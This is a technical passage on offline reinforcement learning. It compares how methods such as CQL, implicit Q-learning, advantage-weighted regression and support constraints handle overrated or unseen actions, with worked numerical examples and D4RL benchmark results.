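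Fujimoto and Gu also found that all the offline methods they tested, including their own, produced unstable policies. A policy with a good average could do very badly in individual episodes, and its performance varied between the last few checkpoints of training. Policies trained online with TD3 were much steadier. Fujimoto and Gu suspect that the offline policies end up in states that the data do not cover. No action is familiar in such a state, so restricting the actor to familiar actions offers little protection.

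### Penalties that apply only outside the support

Later work tried to build a method that enforces a support constraint in practice. *Dual Generator Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Vuong, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) started from generative adversarial networks, in which a generator produces samples and a discriminator learns to distinguish them from real data. If the actor is the generator and the data contain both good and bad actions, its training objectives conflict, because it must copy the bad actions to make its samples indistinguishable from the data but avoid them to earn reward.

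DASCO adds a second generator to produce the actions that the actor leaves out. The discriminator compares an equal mixture of the actor's and the generator's actions with the data, so only the mixture has to match the data. If the match is perfect, the actor's probability π(a|s) plus the second generator's probability equals 2β(a|s), where β is the policy that produced the data. Since probabilities can't be negative, the actor takes any action at most twice as often as β does.

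In the four-action example, an ideal actor under this limit doubles the probability of the highest-scoring action, then that of the next, until no probability is left. It takes C with probability 0.04, B with 0.76 and A with the remaining 0.20. Its true value is 0.04 × 2 + 0.76 × 7 + 0.20 × 5 = 6.40, slightly above best-of-n's best result. The limit keeps it from taking C often, but also from always taking B. In tests on maze data with noisy or biased actions, DASCO did much better than methods that match frequencies.

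In *Policy Constraint by Only Support Constraint for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Gao, Guo and colleagues (2025) removed the penalty inside the support. They compared their method, OSC, with an earlier one, SPOT, which penalizes each action by −ln β(a|s) times a weight k. In the example, this penalty is 0.51k for A, 0.97k for B and 3.91k for C. With SPOT, the actor chooses B when k is between about 0.68 and 4.38. It chooses C when k is smaller, and A when k is larger because A is more common than B. OSC applies a fixed penalty of k to any action below a probability threshold and no penalty to the rest. With a threshold of 0.05, the actor chooses B for every k above 8. With a threshold of 0.01, C is not penalized, and the actor chooses C for every k above 6.

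On nine D4RL robot datasets, OSC scored a total of 818.2, against 773.0 for SPOT, 677.4 for TD3+BC and 602.0 for BCQ. On six maze datasets it scored 374.3, between SPOT's 359.6 and implicit Q-learning's 378.6. On the robot datasets, OSC gained 24.6 points over SPOT on the three "medium" sets, 15.9 on the "medium-expert" sets, which mix medium and expert data, and 4.7 on the three "medium-replay" sets, which hold the training history of a medium policy. These results only partly fit what Gao and colleagues expected, which was that OSC would help most when the behaviour policy is mediocre, because good actions are then rare.

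OSC also estimated β with a diffusion model, which is more accurate than the variational autoencoder in SPOT. When Gao and colleagues combined SPOT's penalty with the same diffusion model, OSC still outperformed it on every robot dataset, so the flat penalty also seems to help. With the autoencoder, however, OSC did badly on many datasets. Its penalty jumps at the threshold, so a small error in an estimated probability can leave a forbidden action unpenalized. A support constraint can therefore beat frequency matching, but it depends more on a good estimate of where the support ends.

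### Separate limits for training and for acting

During training, the actor's choices enter the Bellman targets, where errors spread and build up from state to state. After training, the choices control the robot, and a bad one no longer corrupts the critic. The actor may therefore need a tighter limit during training than afterwards, and Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2023) found in *Mildly Constrained Evaluation Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* that it often does.

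One experiment used a small maze and data from 99 random episodes and one expert episode. An actor with a KL penalty helped to train a critic whose values were close to correct, but the actor chose poor moves far from the goal, where values were so low that the penalty outweighed the gains the critic predicted. Taking the critic's top-scoring move in each state gave an optimal policy, so the constraint had kept the actor from using what the critic had learned.

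On nine D4RL robot datasets, Xu and colleagues varied TD3+BC's weight on the critic from 2.5 to 100. The value estimates exploded at some weights in this range on five of the datasets. They then kept the weight at 2.5 for the actor that supplies the Bellman targets and trained a second policy with a higher weight. This second policy uses the critic but does not affect the critic's training. At suitable weights it beat the original actor on seven of the nine datasets, and on five of them it could use weights that would make ordinary TD3+BC unstable. The chain of actors that Choi and colleagues tested relies on the same separation.

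With one setting for all nine datasets, the second policy raised TD3+BC's average score from 70.0 to 81.9. The largest gain was on Hopper's medium-replay data, from 55.2 to 100.9. On two of the three medium-expert datasets the score fell, from 87.1 to 71.5 on HalfCheetah and from 91.7 to 80.1 on Hopper, which suggests that its limit was too loose for those datasets. Xu and colleagues stress that the second policy still needs some constraint, because the critic remains unreliable far from the data.

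### Training the actor only to imitate

A method that Lin and colleagues proposed in 2026 carries this separation further. Its actor learns only by imitation, and a critic chooses among the actor's proposals. The method resembles BCQ with Φ = 0, except that BCQ also uses its proposals to train the critic. Some earlier methods had a similar design, and Lin and colleagues mainly add a systematic comparison with actors that learn from the critic.

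Their results on the puzzle tasks separate the effect of choosing among proposals from that of how the actor was trained. The table shows success rates in per cent for two actors, both of which use a critic trained by implicit Q-learning.

| Number of proposals | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actor trained with the critic | 32.0 | 63.6 | 71.6 | 64.9 | 68.9 | 66.2 |
| Actor trained only to imitate | 0.0 | 32.0 | 64.4 | 75.6 | 78.2 | 76.4 |

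Most of the improvement over the original 32.0 per cent comes from choosing among proposals, since the actor trained with the critic also reaches 71.6 per cent this way. The imitating actor's best result is only 6.6 points higher, and both results vary by more than that between training runs. The imitating actor needs more proposals to do well, but its success rate falls less when there are many. The critic's ranking is essential to the gain. On the two-cube task, choosing at random among 32 proposals succeeded 6.7 per cent of the time, about the same as taking a single proposal.

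The critic can't select an action that the actor never proposes, so the method misses good actions that are absent from the data or extremely rare in it. The best number of proposals was 16 on the puzzles but four with the two cubes. Changing the number requires no retraining, but Lin and colleagues compared different numbers by running the policies in a simulator. Someone with only a fixed dataset can't do that, and choosing the number by the critic's own estimate would always lead to more proposals.

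## How does conservative Q-learning lower the value of unseen actions?

Conservative Q-learning (CQL) trains the critic to give unfamiliar actions lower scores instead of constraining the actor. In *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) added this to standard algorithms with only about 20 extra lines of code. Unlike BCQ, CQL doesn't need a model that imitates the behaviour policy β.

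### The loss

An ordinary critic minimizes the Bellman error, the squared difference between its score for a recorded action and the Bellman target y. CQL adds two terms:

½ E_data[(Q̂(s,a) − y)²] + α E_μ[Q̂(s,a)] − α E_data[Q̂(s,a)]

Here E_data is an average over the recorded states and actions, and E_μ is an average over the same states with actions drawn from another distribution, μ(a|s). Minimizing the loss lowers the scores of actions drawn from μ and raises the scores of recorded actions. The weight α sets the strength of both effects.

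If the critic is a table, the result has a simple formula. In a given state, an action contributes ½β(Q̂ − y)² + αμQ̂ − αβQ̂ to the loss, where β and μ are its probabilities under the two distributions. Setting the derivative to zero gives β(Q̂ − y) + α(μ − β) = 0, and therefore

Q̂ = y − α(μ/β − 1)

An action loses value if μ picks it more often than β did, and gains value if μ picks it less often. In the four-action example, suppose α is 0.3 and μ picks A, B and C with probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6.

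| Action | β | μ | μ/β | Score before | Score with CQL | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 5 | 5.25 | 5 |
| B | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.79 | 7 | 7.06 | 7 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.60 | 30 | 9 | 0.30 | 2 |

Among these three, the actor now picks B. No target constrains D's score, because β(D) is zero. The only term in the loss that can contain this score is αμ(D)Q̂(D). If μ(D) is zero, the term is zero, so D keeps its score of 15 and the actor picks it. If μ(D) is positive, however small, lowering D's score always reduces the loss, so training pushes the score down without limit.

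The result therefore depends heavily on the choice of μ. In the most common version of CQL, μ(a|s) is proportional to exp Q̂(s,a), so actions that the critic scores higher get more probability. At the original scores, D gets 99.7 per cent of the probability and takes almost all of the first push. As D's score falls, the push shifts to C. The scores of A, B and C settle at about 5.24, 6.80 and 5.80, while D's score keeps falling more and more slowly. C is still overrated by 3.80, but the actor again picks B.

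With continuous actions, the algorithm has to estimate this term from samples. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes μ as a broad mixture that often includes the actor's own choices and random actions. It also describes adjusting the penalty's weight automatically to keep the critic conservative without making it too pessimistic to be useful.

### What the theorems promise

Kumar and colleagues prove that, for a large enough α, CQL underestimates the value of the actor's policy when μ equals that policy. Suppose the actor picks A, B and C with the probabilities μ had above. The policy's true value is 3.80, but the ordinary critic estimates it as 8.00. CQL estimates it as 2.82.

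This lower bound applies to the policy as a whole, not to each action. CQL scores A at 5.25 and B at 7.06, both slightly too high. Dropping the last term of the loss would give a lower bound for every action, with scores of 4.95, 6.76 and 0, but the policy's estimated value would fall further, to 2.52.

How large α has to be depends on the critic's errors. With a single state, CQL lowers the policy's estimated value by α times the chi-squared divergence, which is 17.25 here. The ordinary critic overestimates the value by 4.20, so α must be at least 0.24. With α = 0.2, the estimate is 4.55, which is still above the true value. In a real task the size of the overestimate is unknown, so the theorem uses a worst-case limit on the error from finite data. This limit is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of visits to a state, so more data allow a smaller α.

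Kumar and colleagues also prove that, with a large enough α, CQL makes the gap in value between familiar and unfamiliar actions wider than the true gap. Here the behaviour policy is truly worth 1.90 more than the policy above (5.70 against 3.80). The ordinary critic's estimate for the behaviour policy is 2.16 lower than for the other policy, which reverses their order, while CQL's estimate is 3.02 higher. The wider gap pulls the actor back towards the data.

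CQL is also equivalent to a penalty on the actor. The policy with the highest estimated value maximizes its return in the recorded data minus α/(1 − γ) times its average chi-squared divergence from β. The table shows which policy maximizes this objective in the example, where the factor 1/(1 − γ) drops out because there are no later states. Researchers have since used chi-squared penalties for language models.

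| α | Chance of A | Chance of B | Chance of C | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.68 | 3.58 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.76 | 0.24 | 5.80 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 6.43 |
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 6.05 |
| 10 | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 5.73 |

The actor exploits C when α is small and imitates the data when α is large. The policy always gives C some probability, because when that probability is very small, the penalty is smaller than the reward the critic predicts. It never takes D, because giving D any probability would make the chi-squared divergence infinite.

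### Where neural networks break the assumptions

The formula for tables sets each action's score separately. A neural network can't do this, because its scores for similar actions move together. The dial version of the example, with A to D at positions 1, 2, 3 and 6, shows how this can cause a problem. Suppose the critic's scores must lie on a straight line when plotted against the dial's position. With α = 0.3 and the same μ as before, CQL reduces the line's slope from 2 to 0.86. The scores become 5.48 for A, 6.34 for B, 7.19 for C and 9.77 for D, so the actor still picks D.

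If μ picks only D, which the actor should avoid, the slope falls to −2.84 and D's score to −7.19. But with this slope, A scores 7.03 and B only 4.19, so the actor picks A instead of B, the best action.

The proofs can cover a critic of limited form if α is larger. With the straight line and the original μ, the lower bound on the policy's value requires an α of about 1.02, four times as large as with a table. Kumar and colleagues also extend the result to neural networks, but only by assuming that a network responds to each small training step almost like a linear model. They leave a rigorous analysis of deep networks to future work.

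The main proofs also assume that every action has some probability in the data, which can't hold for a robot with infinitely many possible actions. When μ follows the critic's scores, the proof requires the actor to change slowly, so Kumar and colleagues gave the actor a learning rate of 0.00003, compared with 0.0001 or 0.0003 for the critic.

### Predicted and actual returns

The theorems don't fully cover neural networks, so the most relevant experiment compares the return the critic predicts with the return the actor gets. Kumar and colleagues did this on three Hopper datasets, comparing CQL with BEAR, which constrains the actor, and with ensembles that use the lowest score from several critics. The table shows the predicted return minus the actual return, so positive numbers are overestimates.

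| Hopper data | CQL | CQL without the last term | 2 critics | 20 critics | BEAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium-expert | −43 | −151 | 3.7 million | 24,050 | 66 |
| Mixed | −11 | −23 | 15 million | 2,470 | 1,399 |
| Medium | −7 | −157 | 26 trillion | 885,000 | 4 |

Only the two versions of CQL stayed below the actual return on all three datasets. The last term of the loss made their estimates less pessimistic, as the theory predicts. Adding critics reduced overestimation overall, but not steadily. On the medium data, ten critics overestimated the return by about a trillion, compared with 438 million for four. BEAR's estimate was slightly closer to the actual return than CQL's on the medium data but far too high on the mixed data. These are averages for a single simulated robot, so they don't show that the bound holds in every state or task.

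A second test compared the critic's score for the recorded action with its highest score among several random actions. The recorded action generally scored higher with CQL, while a random action usually scored higher with BEAR. On expert data, the gap under BEAR grew during training until the actor's performance collapsed. A constraint on the actor can therefore leave a growing error in the critic, which becomes dangerous if the constraint fails.

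An and colleagues later got good performance from up to 500 critics, so the ensemble results are less conclusive than they look. But an ensemble only makes the Bellman targets more conservative. In *Supported Value Regularization for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out that this gives the critics no direct training on unseen actions.

### Results in 2020

On D4RL's simulated robots, CQL roughly matched the best earlier methods when a single policy had produced the data. Its advantage was much larger on some datasets that mixed data from different policies. On Hopper data that combined random and expert behaviour, it scored 110.5, while the best alternative scored 11.1. In the largest maze for a simulated four-legged robot, CQL scored about 15 on both datasets, and all the other methods scored zero.

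Kumar and colleagues also tested a version for discrete actions on Atari games. With 1 per cent of a DQN agent's recorded play, CQL scored 14,012 on Q*bert, against 384 for the better of two rival methods. With 10 per cent, its lead was smaller, and it lost on Seaquest and Asterix.

At least one of the large margins is doubtful. On Walker2d's medium-expert data, CQL scored 98.7 and the best rival 11.3, but all five rivals have the same scores there as on Walker2d's mixed data, which looks like a copying error. In Mao and colleagues' comparison, which uses a later version of the datasets, simple imitation scores 101.2 on the medium-expert data and CQL scores 107.9.

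### When the rare action is the good one

CQL lowers C's score because C is rare, whether that score reflects a lucky result or C's true value. If C were truly worth 9, it would still end up at 0.30 in the first calculation, and the actor would miss the best recorded action.

Zhang, Shao and colleagues (2021), in *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tested this weakness on datasets of a million transitions that mixed random and expert data. As they raised the share of random data from 50 to 90 per cent, CQL's scores on Walker2d and HalfCheetah fell. To address this, they reduce the penalty by an amount that depends on how far the actor has moved from β, and they train more often on rare kinds of transition.

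Mao and colleagues trace the problem to the ratio μ/β. CQL lowers the value of a good action once the actor takes it more often than β did, and it raises the value of bad actions that are common in the dataset but rare under the actor. Mao and colleagues instead propose Supported Value Regularization (SVR), which lowers only the values of actions outside β's support.

SVR first penalizes scores on actions drawn from a distribution u that covers every possible action. It then subtracts the same penalty on recorded actions, with each one weighted by u/β. Suppose u gives each of the four actions probability 0.25. The first step penalizes all four with weight 0.25, and the second cancels the penalty on A, B and C, so only D's remains. This penalty pulls D's score towards the lowest return possible in the task but not below it, whereas CQL's penalty has no such limit.

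Mao and colleagues prove that, when values are stored in a table, SVR keeps improving the actor until it reaches the best policy within the support. They tested this in a small maze using 10,000 random moves, after deleting from the data every move to the right in one corner of the maze. SVR found the best route that the remaining data allowed. CQL didn't overestimate the value of its policy, but it failed to converge and performed poorly. When they mixed random and expert data for four robots, CQL's scores dropped sharply once the expert share fell to 20 per cent, while SVR still scored well and sometimes matched the expert.

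The four-action example shows a drawback of SVR, which leaves A, B and C at 5, 7 and 9, so the actor picks C and gets 2. The proof assumes that the Bellman targets for recorded actions are exact, but C's target may be based on two lucky outcomes. CQL penalizes rare actions, which protects the actor here but hurts it when the rare action is truly good. Which method is safer depends on whether rare high scores in the data are more often flukes or real successes.

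### Putting a floor under the penalty

Unlimited pessimism causes another problem when an actor trained offline goes on to learn online. If the critic scores an acceptable but unseen action at minus a thousand, correcting that score may take many updates. *Cal-QL* (Nakamoto et al., 2023) therefore stops CQL's penalty once an action's score has fallen to the value of a reference policy, which may be β. The method changes one line of code and outperformed earlier methods on nine of 11 tasks with online fine-tuning.

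In the example, β is worth 5.70. With α = 0.3 and a μ that also sometimes picks D, C and D settle at 5.70, while B stays at about 7.06. The actor still picks B, and D's score no longer falls indefinitely.

*RankQ* (Choi and Xu, 2026) shows why the floor helps. In a toy problem with two-dimensional actions, CQL's scores and their slopes were several orders of magnitude larger than those of other methods. The actor learns by following these slopes, so its updates can become unstable. Cal-QL kept the scores at a reasonable scale, but both methods still favour recorded actions over all others, even when they come from failed attempts.

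RankQ replaces the uniform penalty with a ranking. It trains the critic to score a successful recorded action highest, followed by a slightly altered copy, a heavily altered copy, and a random action. A recorded action from a failed attempt only has to score above a random one. The ranking assumes that actions close to a successful one tend to be better than distant ones. Choi and Xu acknowledge that this can be wrong in individual cases.

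RankQ was used to fine-tune a robot model that takes images and language as input. With only 200 recorded attempts per task and some online practice, the model's average success rate on three simulated tasks was 38.2 percentage points above the next best method's. After the model was trained with more data in simulation, a real robot's success rate at stacking cubes rose from 43.1 to 88.9 per cent. New experience corrected the critic throughout the online phase, so these results don't show how well the ranking would protect an actor that has only a fixed dataset.

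A floor on the values doesn't make it safe to switch to ordinary online training either. *SMAC* reports that actors trained with CQL, Cal-QL and other offline methods often got worse as soon as training switched to plain soft actor-critic. A larger dataset didn't prevent this drop in performance, even when it was large enough to learn an optimal policy.

### CQL in recent comparisons

CQL is still a standard baseline, but newer methods often beat it. In *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Oh (2026) keep CQL's penalty but change the Bellman target. Their method, CPQL, builds the target from up to five consecutive recorded steps, so the target depends less on the critic's estimate of the value of the actor's next action. The table gives average D4RL scores.

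| Method | 15 walking and running datasets | 8 robot-hand datasets | 6 maze datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | 67.3 | 11.7 | 50.6 |
| TD3+BC | 67.5 | 14.5 | 27.3 |
| Implicit Q-learning | 68.9 | 14.8 | 63.0 |
| CPQL | 83.5 | 20.8 | 66.3 |

CQL performs about as well as TD3+BC and implicit Q-learning on the walking and running tasks, and much better than TD3+BC in the mazes. CPQL outperforms CQL by a wide margin in all three groups of tasks. Kim and Oh also found that CQL's performance on Walker2d depended heavily on α, while CPQL did well over a wider range of α values.

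The exact gaps deserve some caution. All 15 of CQL's walking and running scores match those in Mao and colleagues' table to the decimal, so they probably don't come from a new attempt to tune CQL. Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Clean Slate for Offline RL* that published scores are often not comparable, because researchers tune their methods by running the trained policies in the simulator, and some do this far more than others. Because CQL is so sensitive to α, tuning in the simulator also hides how hard it is to choose α from a fixed dataset alone.

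## Does weighted regression on recorded actions remove the problem?

Conservative Q-learning has to score unseen actions to push their scores down. Weighted regression avoids unseen actions by training the actor to copy recorded ones, with more weight on those the critic rates highly. In the four-action example, the actor never trains on D, however high its score, but it does train on C, with extra weight because C's score is inflated.

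### From a KL penalty to weighted copying

The method follows from putting a price on moving away from the behaviour policy β. In a single state, let the actor maximize its estimated value minus λ times its KL divergence from β:

Σ π(a)Q̂(a) − λ Σ π(a) ln(π(a)/β(a))

At the best policy, shifting a little probability from one action to another can't bring any gain. This means that Q̂(a) − λ ln(π(a)/β(a)) must be the same for every action the policy uses. Solving for π gives

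π*(a|s) = β(a|s) exp(Q̂(s,a)/λ) / Z(s)

where Z(s) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. The setting λ is the temperature. When it is very high, the exponential is almost the same for every action and the policy copies β. As it approaches zero, the policy settles on the highest-scoring action that β ever takes. An action that β never takes keeps a probability of zero at any temperature.

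The formula contains β, whose probabilities are unknown, but the recorded actions are samples from β, and samples are enough. To bring a network's policy π close to π*, training can minimize the KL divergence between them, averaged under π*. That amounts to maximizing the average of ln π(a|s) under π*. Since π* is just β times a weight, this becomes a weighted average over the data:

E_data[exp(Â(s,a)/λ) ln π(a|s)]

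Here Â(s,a) = Q̂(s,a) − V̂(s) is the advantage, and V̂(s) is the estimated value of the state. Subtracting V̂(s) replaces the division by Z(s), which is hard to compute. The subtraction changes all the weights in a state by the same factor, so it affects how much each state counts but not the choice between actions. Without it, states with high values would dominate the fit.

*Advantage-Weighted Regression* (Peng, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) derives this rule from a fixed limit on the KL divergence, with λ as the multiplier that enforces the limit. The implementation keeps λ constant, so it does not hold the divergence to a set limit.

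Suppose the data contain 100 visits to the four-action state, with A taken 60 times, B 38 times and C twice. If λ is 1 and V̂ is 5.84, each record of A has a weight of 0.43, each record of B 3.19, and each record of C 23.6. The two records of C make up 24 per cent of the total weight.

### Where the weights come from

Advantage-weighted regression (AWR), in its original form, has no Q-function. It fits V̂ to the returns in the data and estimates an action's advantage as the return that followed it minus V̂(s). (Peng and colleagues mostly used a less noisy variant that replaces later rewards with V̂'s estimates.) The procedure never scores an unrecorded action. On a fixed dataset, it amounts to one step of improvement over β.

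The drawback is that returns include luck. *Critic Regularized Regression* (Wang, Novikov et al., 2020) gives an example with two slot-machine arms. The first pays 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the second always pays 0.9. Two thirds of the recorded pulls are of the first arm. The second arm pays more on average, but AWR gives the first arm e^(0.1/λ) + e^(−0.9/λ) times as much total weight as the second, which is more than 1 at every temperature λ. Each lucky pull of the first arm gets more weight than any pull of the second, and more data of the same kind wouldn't help.

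*An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026) describes a related bias in a method that learns V̂ but no Q-function. The method estimates the advantage as V̂(s′) − V̂(s), so an action gets credit for reaching s′ even when that happened by chance.

A Q-function can average out the luck. It also makes better use of data from older policies, and *Real-World Reinforcement Learning of Active Perception Behaviors* (2025) gives this as the reason for switching from returns to a learned critic. Nair, Gupta and colleagues (2020) made the switch in *AWAC* so that a robot could learn from recorded data first and then improve through practice. In their test on the HalfCheetah robot, AWR learned about ten times more slowly than methods with a bootstrapped critic. BEAR also improved slowly. It constrains the actor with an explicit model of β, which weighted regression does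 not need, and such models fitted the data worse as new experience arrived.

AWAC's critic learns from ordinary Bellman targets, which include the critic's own score for the actor's next action. Its errors on unfamiliar actions can therefore still spread to other states, although weighted regression makes this less likely.

Critic-regularized regression (CRR) trains its critic in the same way. It also samples actions from the actor to estimate V̂(s), so new actions can affect the weights directly. Its exponential version is equivalent to AWAC. A second version copies an action only if its estimated advantage is positive. Wang and colleagues tested both versions on simulated control tasks. On a humanoid running task, the exponential version scored 586, against 382 for plain imitation, 22 for BCQ and 1 for an unconstrained actor-critic method. The unconstrained method was competitive on several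 easier tasks, such as keeping a two-legged walker upright, where it scored 929 to the exponential version's 797.

How well this actor rule works depends heavily on the critic. On nine D4RL locomotion datasets, AWAC scored a total of 450.7 in one comparison, slightly below plain imitation's 466.7. Kang, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, raised CRR's total on the same tasks from 525.2 to 702.3 by changing implementation details. The two most important changes were using the lower of two critics' scores and adding layer normalization, which keeps the signals inside the network on a steady scale. Removing them from the improved version lowered its score by 20.8 and 16.5 per cent respectively. Using the lower score is a standard guard against overestimation, so its large effect suggests that copying recorded actions isn't enough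 to make the critic's errors harmless.

### Implicit Q-learning

Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, wanted a critic that looks for the best recorded action in each state without ever scoring an unrecorded one. This is in-sample learning in the strict sense. Their method, IQL, replaces the maximum over actions with an expectile, a kind of lopsided average. It fits V̂(s) by minimizing

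E_data[w (Q̂(s,a) − V̂(s))²]

where the weight w is τ if Q̂(s,a) is above V̂(s), and 1 − τ if it is below. At τ = 0.5, both sides count equally and V̂ is the ordinary mean. At τ = 0.9, an action that scores above V̂ counts nine times as much as one that scores below it, so V̂ moves up towards the better actions.

With the four actions' scores held fixed, V̂ is 5.84 at τ = 0.5, 6.28 at 0.7, 6.80 at 0.9 and 7.93 at 0.99, and it approaches 9 as τ approaches 1. D's score of 15 does not affect V̂ because D is not in the data. For the earlier action that leads to this state, the Bellman target at τ = 0.9 is 0.99 × 6.80 = 6.73. This is close to the 6.93 that a perfect actor could get, and below the 14.85 from unconstrained training.

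Bellman targets vary with both the action chosen and the random transition that follows, so applying the expectile directly to them would overestimate the value of actions that sometimes lead to lucky transitions. If C pays 9 one time in five and 0.25 otherwise, as before, the 0.9 expectile of its payments is 6.3, more than three times its true value, even with unlimited data. Kostrikov and colleagues therefore use two functions. V̂ takes an expectile over actions, while Q̂ is fitted to r + γV̂(s′) with the ordinary squared error, which averages over transitions.

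The separate function removes this bias, but it can't correct for a small sample in which C happened to pay 9 every time.

Kostrikov and colleagues prove that, as τ approaches 1, V̂(s) approaches the value of choosing the best action in β's support at s and in every later state. The result assumes a perfect fit and no sampling error. Tabular batch-constrained Q-learning has the same target, so IQL has the same weakness in the limit, because the "best" action is the one with the highest Q̂, which is C in the example.

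In practice τ stays below 1. Kostrikov and colleagues used 0.7 for locomotion and 0.9 for mazes, partly because high values make the fit harder. Kang and colleagues found that a higher expectile reduced IQL's locomotion score by 16.2 per cent. Exploitation of overrated actions would produce such a drop, but changes to the learning rate and the reward scale lowered the score about as much, so the result may only show that IQL is hard to tune.

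The methods differ as follows in what they ask of the critic:

| Method | What the critic learns from | Does it score unrecorded actions? |
|---|---|---|
| AWR | Recorded returns | No |
| AWAC | Bellman targets with the actor's next action | Yes |
| CRR | As AWAC, with the actor's samples also used for V̂ | Yes |
| IQL | Bellman targets with an expectile over recorded actions | No |

### Finding a route that nobody took

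After training the critic, IQL obtains its actor by weighted regression. One-step methods can use the same kind of regression, but their critic estimates the value of β itself. AntMaze, in which a simulated four-legged robot has to walk to a goal, shows how much this difference can matter. The data for the medium and large mazes contain few or no good complete routes, so the actor has to join pieces of different recordings. The table shows average scores from Kostrikov and colleagues, with two datasets for each maze size.

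| Tasks | One-step | AWAC | CQL | IQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine locomotion datasets | 76.1 | 50.1 | 77.6 | 76.9 |
| Small maze | 62.5 | 53.0 | 79.0 | 74.9 |
| Medium maze | 0.2 | 0.4 | 57.5 | 70.6 |
| Large maze | 0.0 | 0.5 | 15.4 | 43.6 |

On the locomotion data, one step of policy improvement works as well as many, but in the larger mazes it fails completely. A smaller experiment by Kostrikov and colleagues suggests why. They built a U-shaped maze with one perfect recording and 99 of random movement. A critic that estimates the value of this mostly random behaviour gives very low values to states far from the goal, since a random walker rarely reaches the goal from them. The differences between good and bad moves are then too small to guide the actor. IQL's values were close to correct along the whole route.

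Like IQL, AWAC bootstraps over many steps, but it scored almost nothing in the larger mazes, so bootstrapping alone doesn't explain IQL's success. IQL appears to succeed because it takes the best recorded action into account without scoring unrecorded ones.

### A one-step loss with a long view

The actor is trained by supervised learning on examples that each consist of a state, the action recorded there and a weight. The loss contains no future states or rewards, so someone who saw only this part of the code might conclude that the actor learns to imitate recorded actions without accounting for later steps.

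In IQL, training the critic propagates information about distant rewards back through the data, so the weight on each recorded action depends on the estimated long-term return. A robot trained to copy actions with these weights can therefore learn to cross a maze, but errors in the critic's estimates for later states also affect how strongly it copies each action.

Suppose an earlier state has two equally common recorded actions. One ends the task with a reward of 7.2. The other leads to the four-action state, where the best possible result is 7, or 6.93 after discounting, so the first action is better. With τ = 0.9, the critic's estimate for the second action is 6.73, and the actor takes the first more often. With τ = 0.99, C's inflated score raises the estimate for the second action to 0.99 × 7.93 = 7.85. At λ = 0.5, the actor then takes the wrong action about 3.7 times as often as the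 right one, since e^((7.85−7.2)/0.5) ≈ 3.7.

### Lowering the temperature

Now return to the four-action state with the critic's scores fixed. The exact solution π* gives these results:

| Temperature λ | Chance of A | Chance of B | Chance of C | Critic's estimate | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.02 | 5.84 | 5.70 |
| 4 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.04 | 6.15 | 5.85 |
| 2 | 0.34 | 0.58 | 0.08 | 6.49 | 5.91 |
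| 1 | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.24 | 7.22 | 5.52 |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.26 | 0.74 | 8.46 | 3.30 |
| Approaching 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 9 | 2 |

This is overoptimization without any unseen actions. Lowering the temperature helps at first because the actor replaces A with B, and the true value peaks at about 5.91 near λ = 2. Below about λ = 1.15, the actor does worse than the policy that supplied the data, and below λ = 0.68 it takes C more often than B. The critic's estimate keeps rising as the temperature falls, so it doesn't reveal the decline in true value.

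The best result here is also lower than the 6.36 that best-of-n sampling reached with the same critic. The exponential weight depends only on an action's score, so it raises C's probability relative to B's by a factor of e^(2/λ), however rare C is. Best-of-n sampling limits the density ratio, which restricts how much C's probability can grow.

Implementations often cap the weights, which reduces the problem. Very large weights can make training unstable, so Peng and colleagues cap them, and IQL caps them at 100. At λ = 0.5 and V̂ = 5.84, C's weight would be 556 without a cap. Cutting it to 100 lowers C's share from 0.74 to 0.33 and raises the true value from 3.30 to 5.29. The cap therefore also limits how far the actor can shift towards a rare action.

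CRR's yes-or-no version has no temperature, but it has a similar problem. If the actor starts as a copy of β, its estimated value is 5.84. A's estimated value is lower, so A drops out. The actor then copies only B and C in their recorded proportions, with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05. Its true value rises to 6.75, which is better than at any temperature in the table. But its estimated value rises to 7.10, above B's 7, so if training continues, B drops out as well and only C remains.

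### How the copy can leave the data

The formula for π* always gives D zero probability, but the network that approximates π* may give it some. Wang and colleagues prove that CRR stays within the support when the policy is a table that stores separate probabilities for every state. A robot's actor can't do that, so the proof doesn't cover it.

IQL's actor outputs a single Gaussian, a bell curve over actions. Suppose recorded drivers avoid an obstacle by steering to −1 or +1, equally often and with equal success. The best-fitting bell curve has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It peaks at 0, which steers into the obstacle, and puts 38 per cent of its probability within 0.5 of that point. The fitting loss is averaged over recorded actions, so it penalizes the curve for giving any of them low probability but doesn't directly penalize it for covering the space between them. A lower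 temperature helps only if the critic rates one side higher.

Weighted regression is often described as keeping the actor in the convex hull of the recorded actions, which is the set of all their weighted averages. *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* still gives this as a reason to use the method. This guarantee is weaker than a support constraint because the hull can include actions that nobody took. If every recorded driver steered either −1 or +1, for example, the hull would still include steering straight ahead.

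More flexible actors, such as diffusion models, can represent both clusters. Even so, the critic-weighted diffusion actor that Lin and colleagues tested often left the region where most of an imitator's actions lie. Leaving that region does not necessarily mean leaving the support. In the four-action example, A and B make up 98 per cent of the behaviour policy's choices, so C would fall outside a region drawn to hold 95 per cent of them. An actor that followed π* perfectly at λ = 1 would then be outside the region 24 per cent of the time without ever leaving the support. Lin and colleagues note that their measure is not a formal test for out-of-distribution actions.

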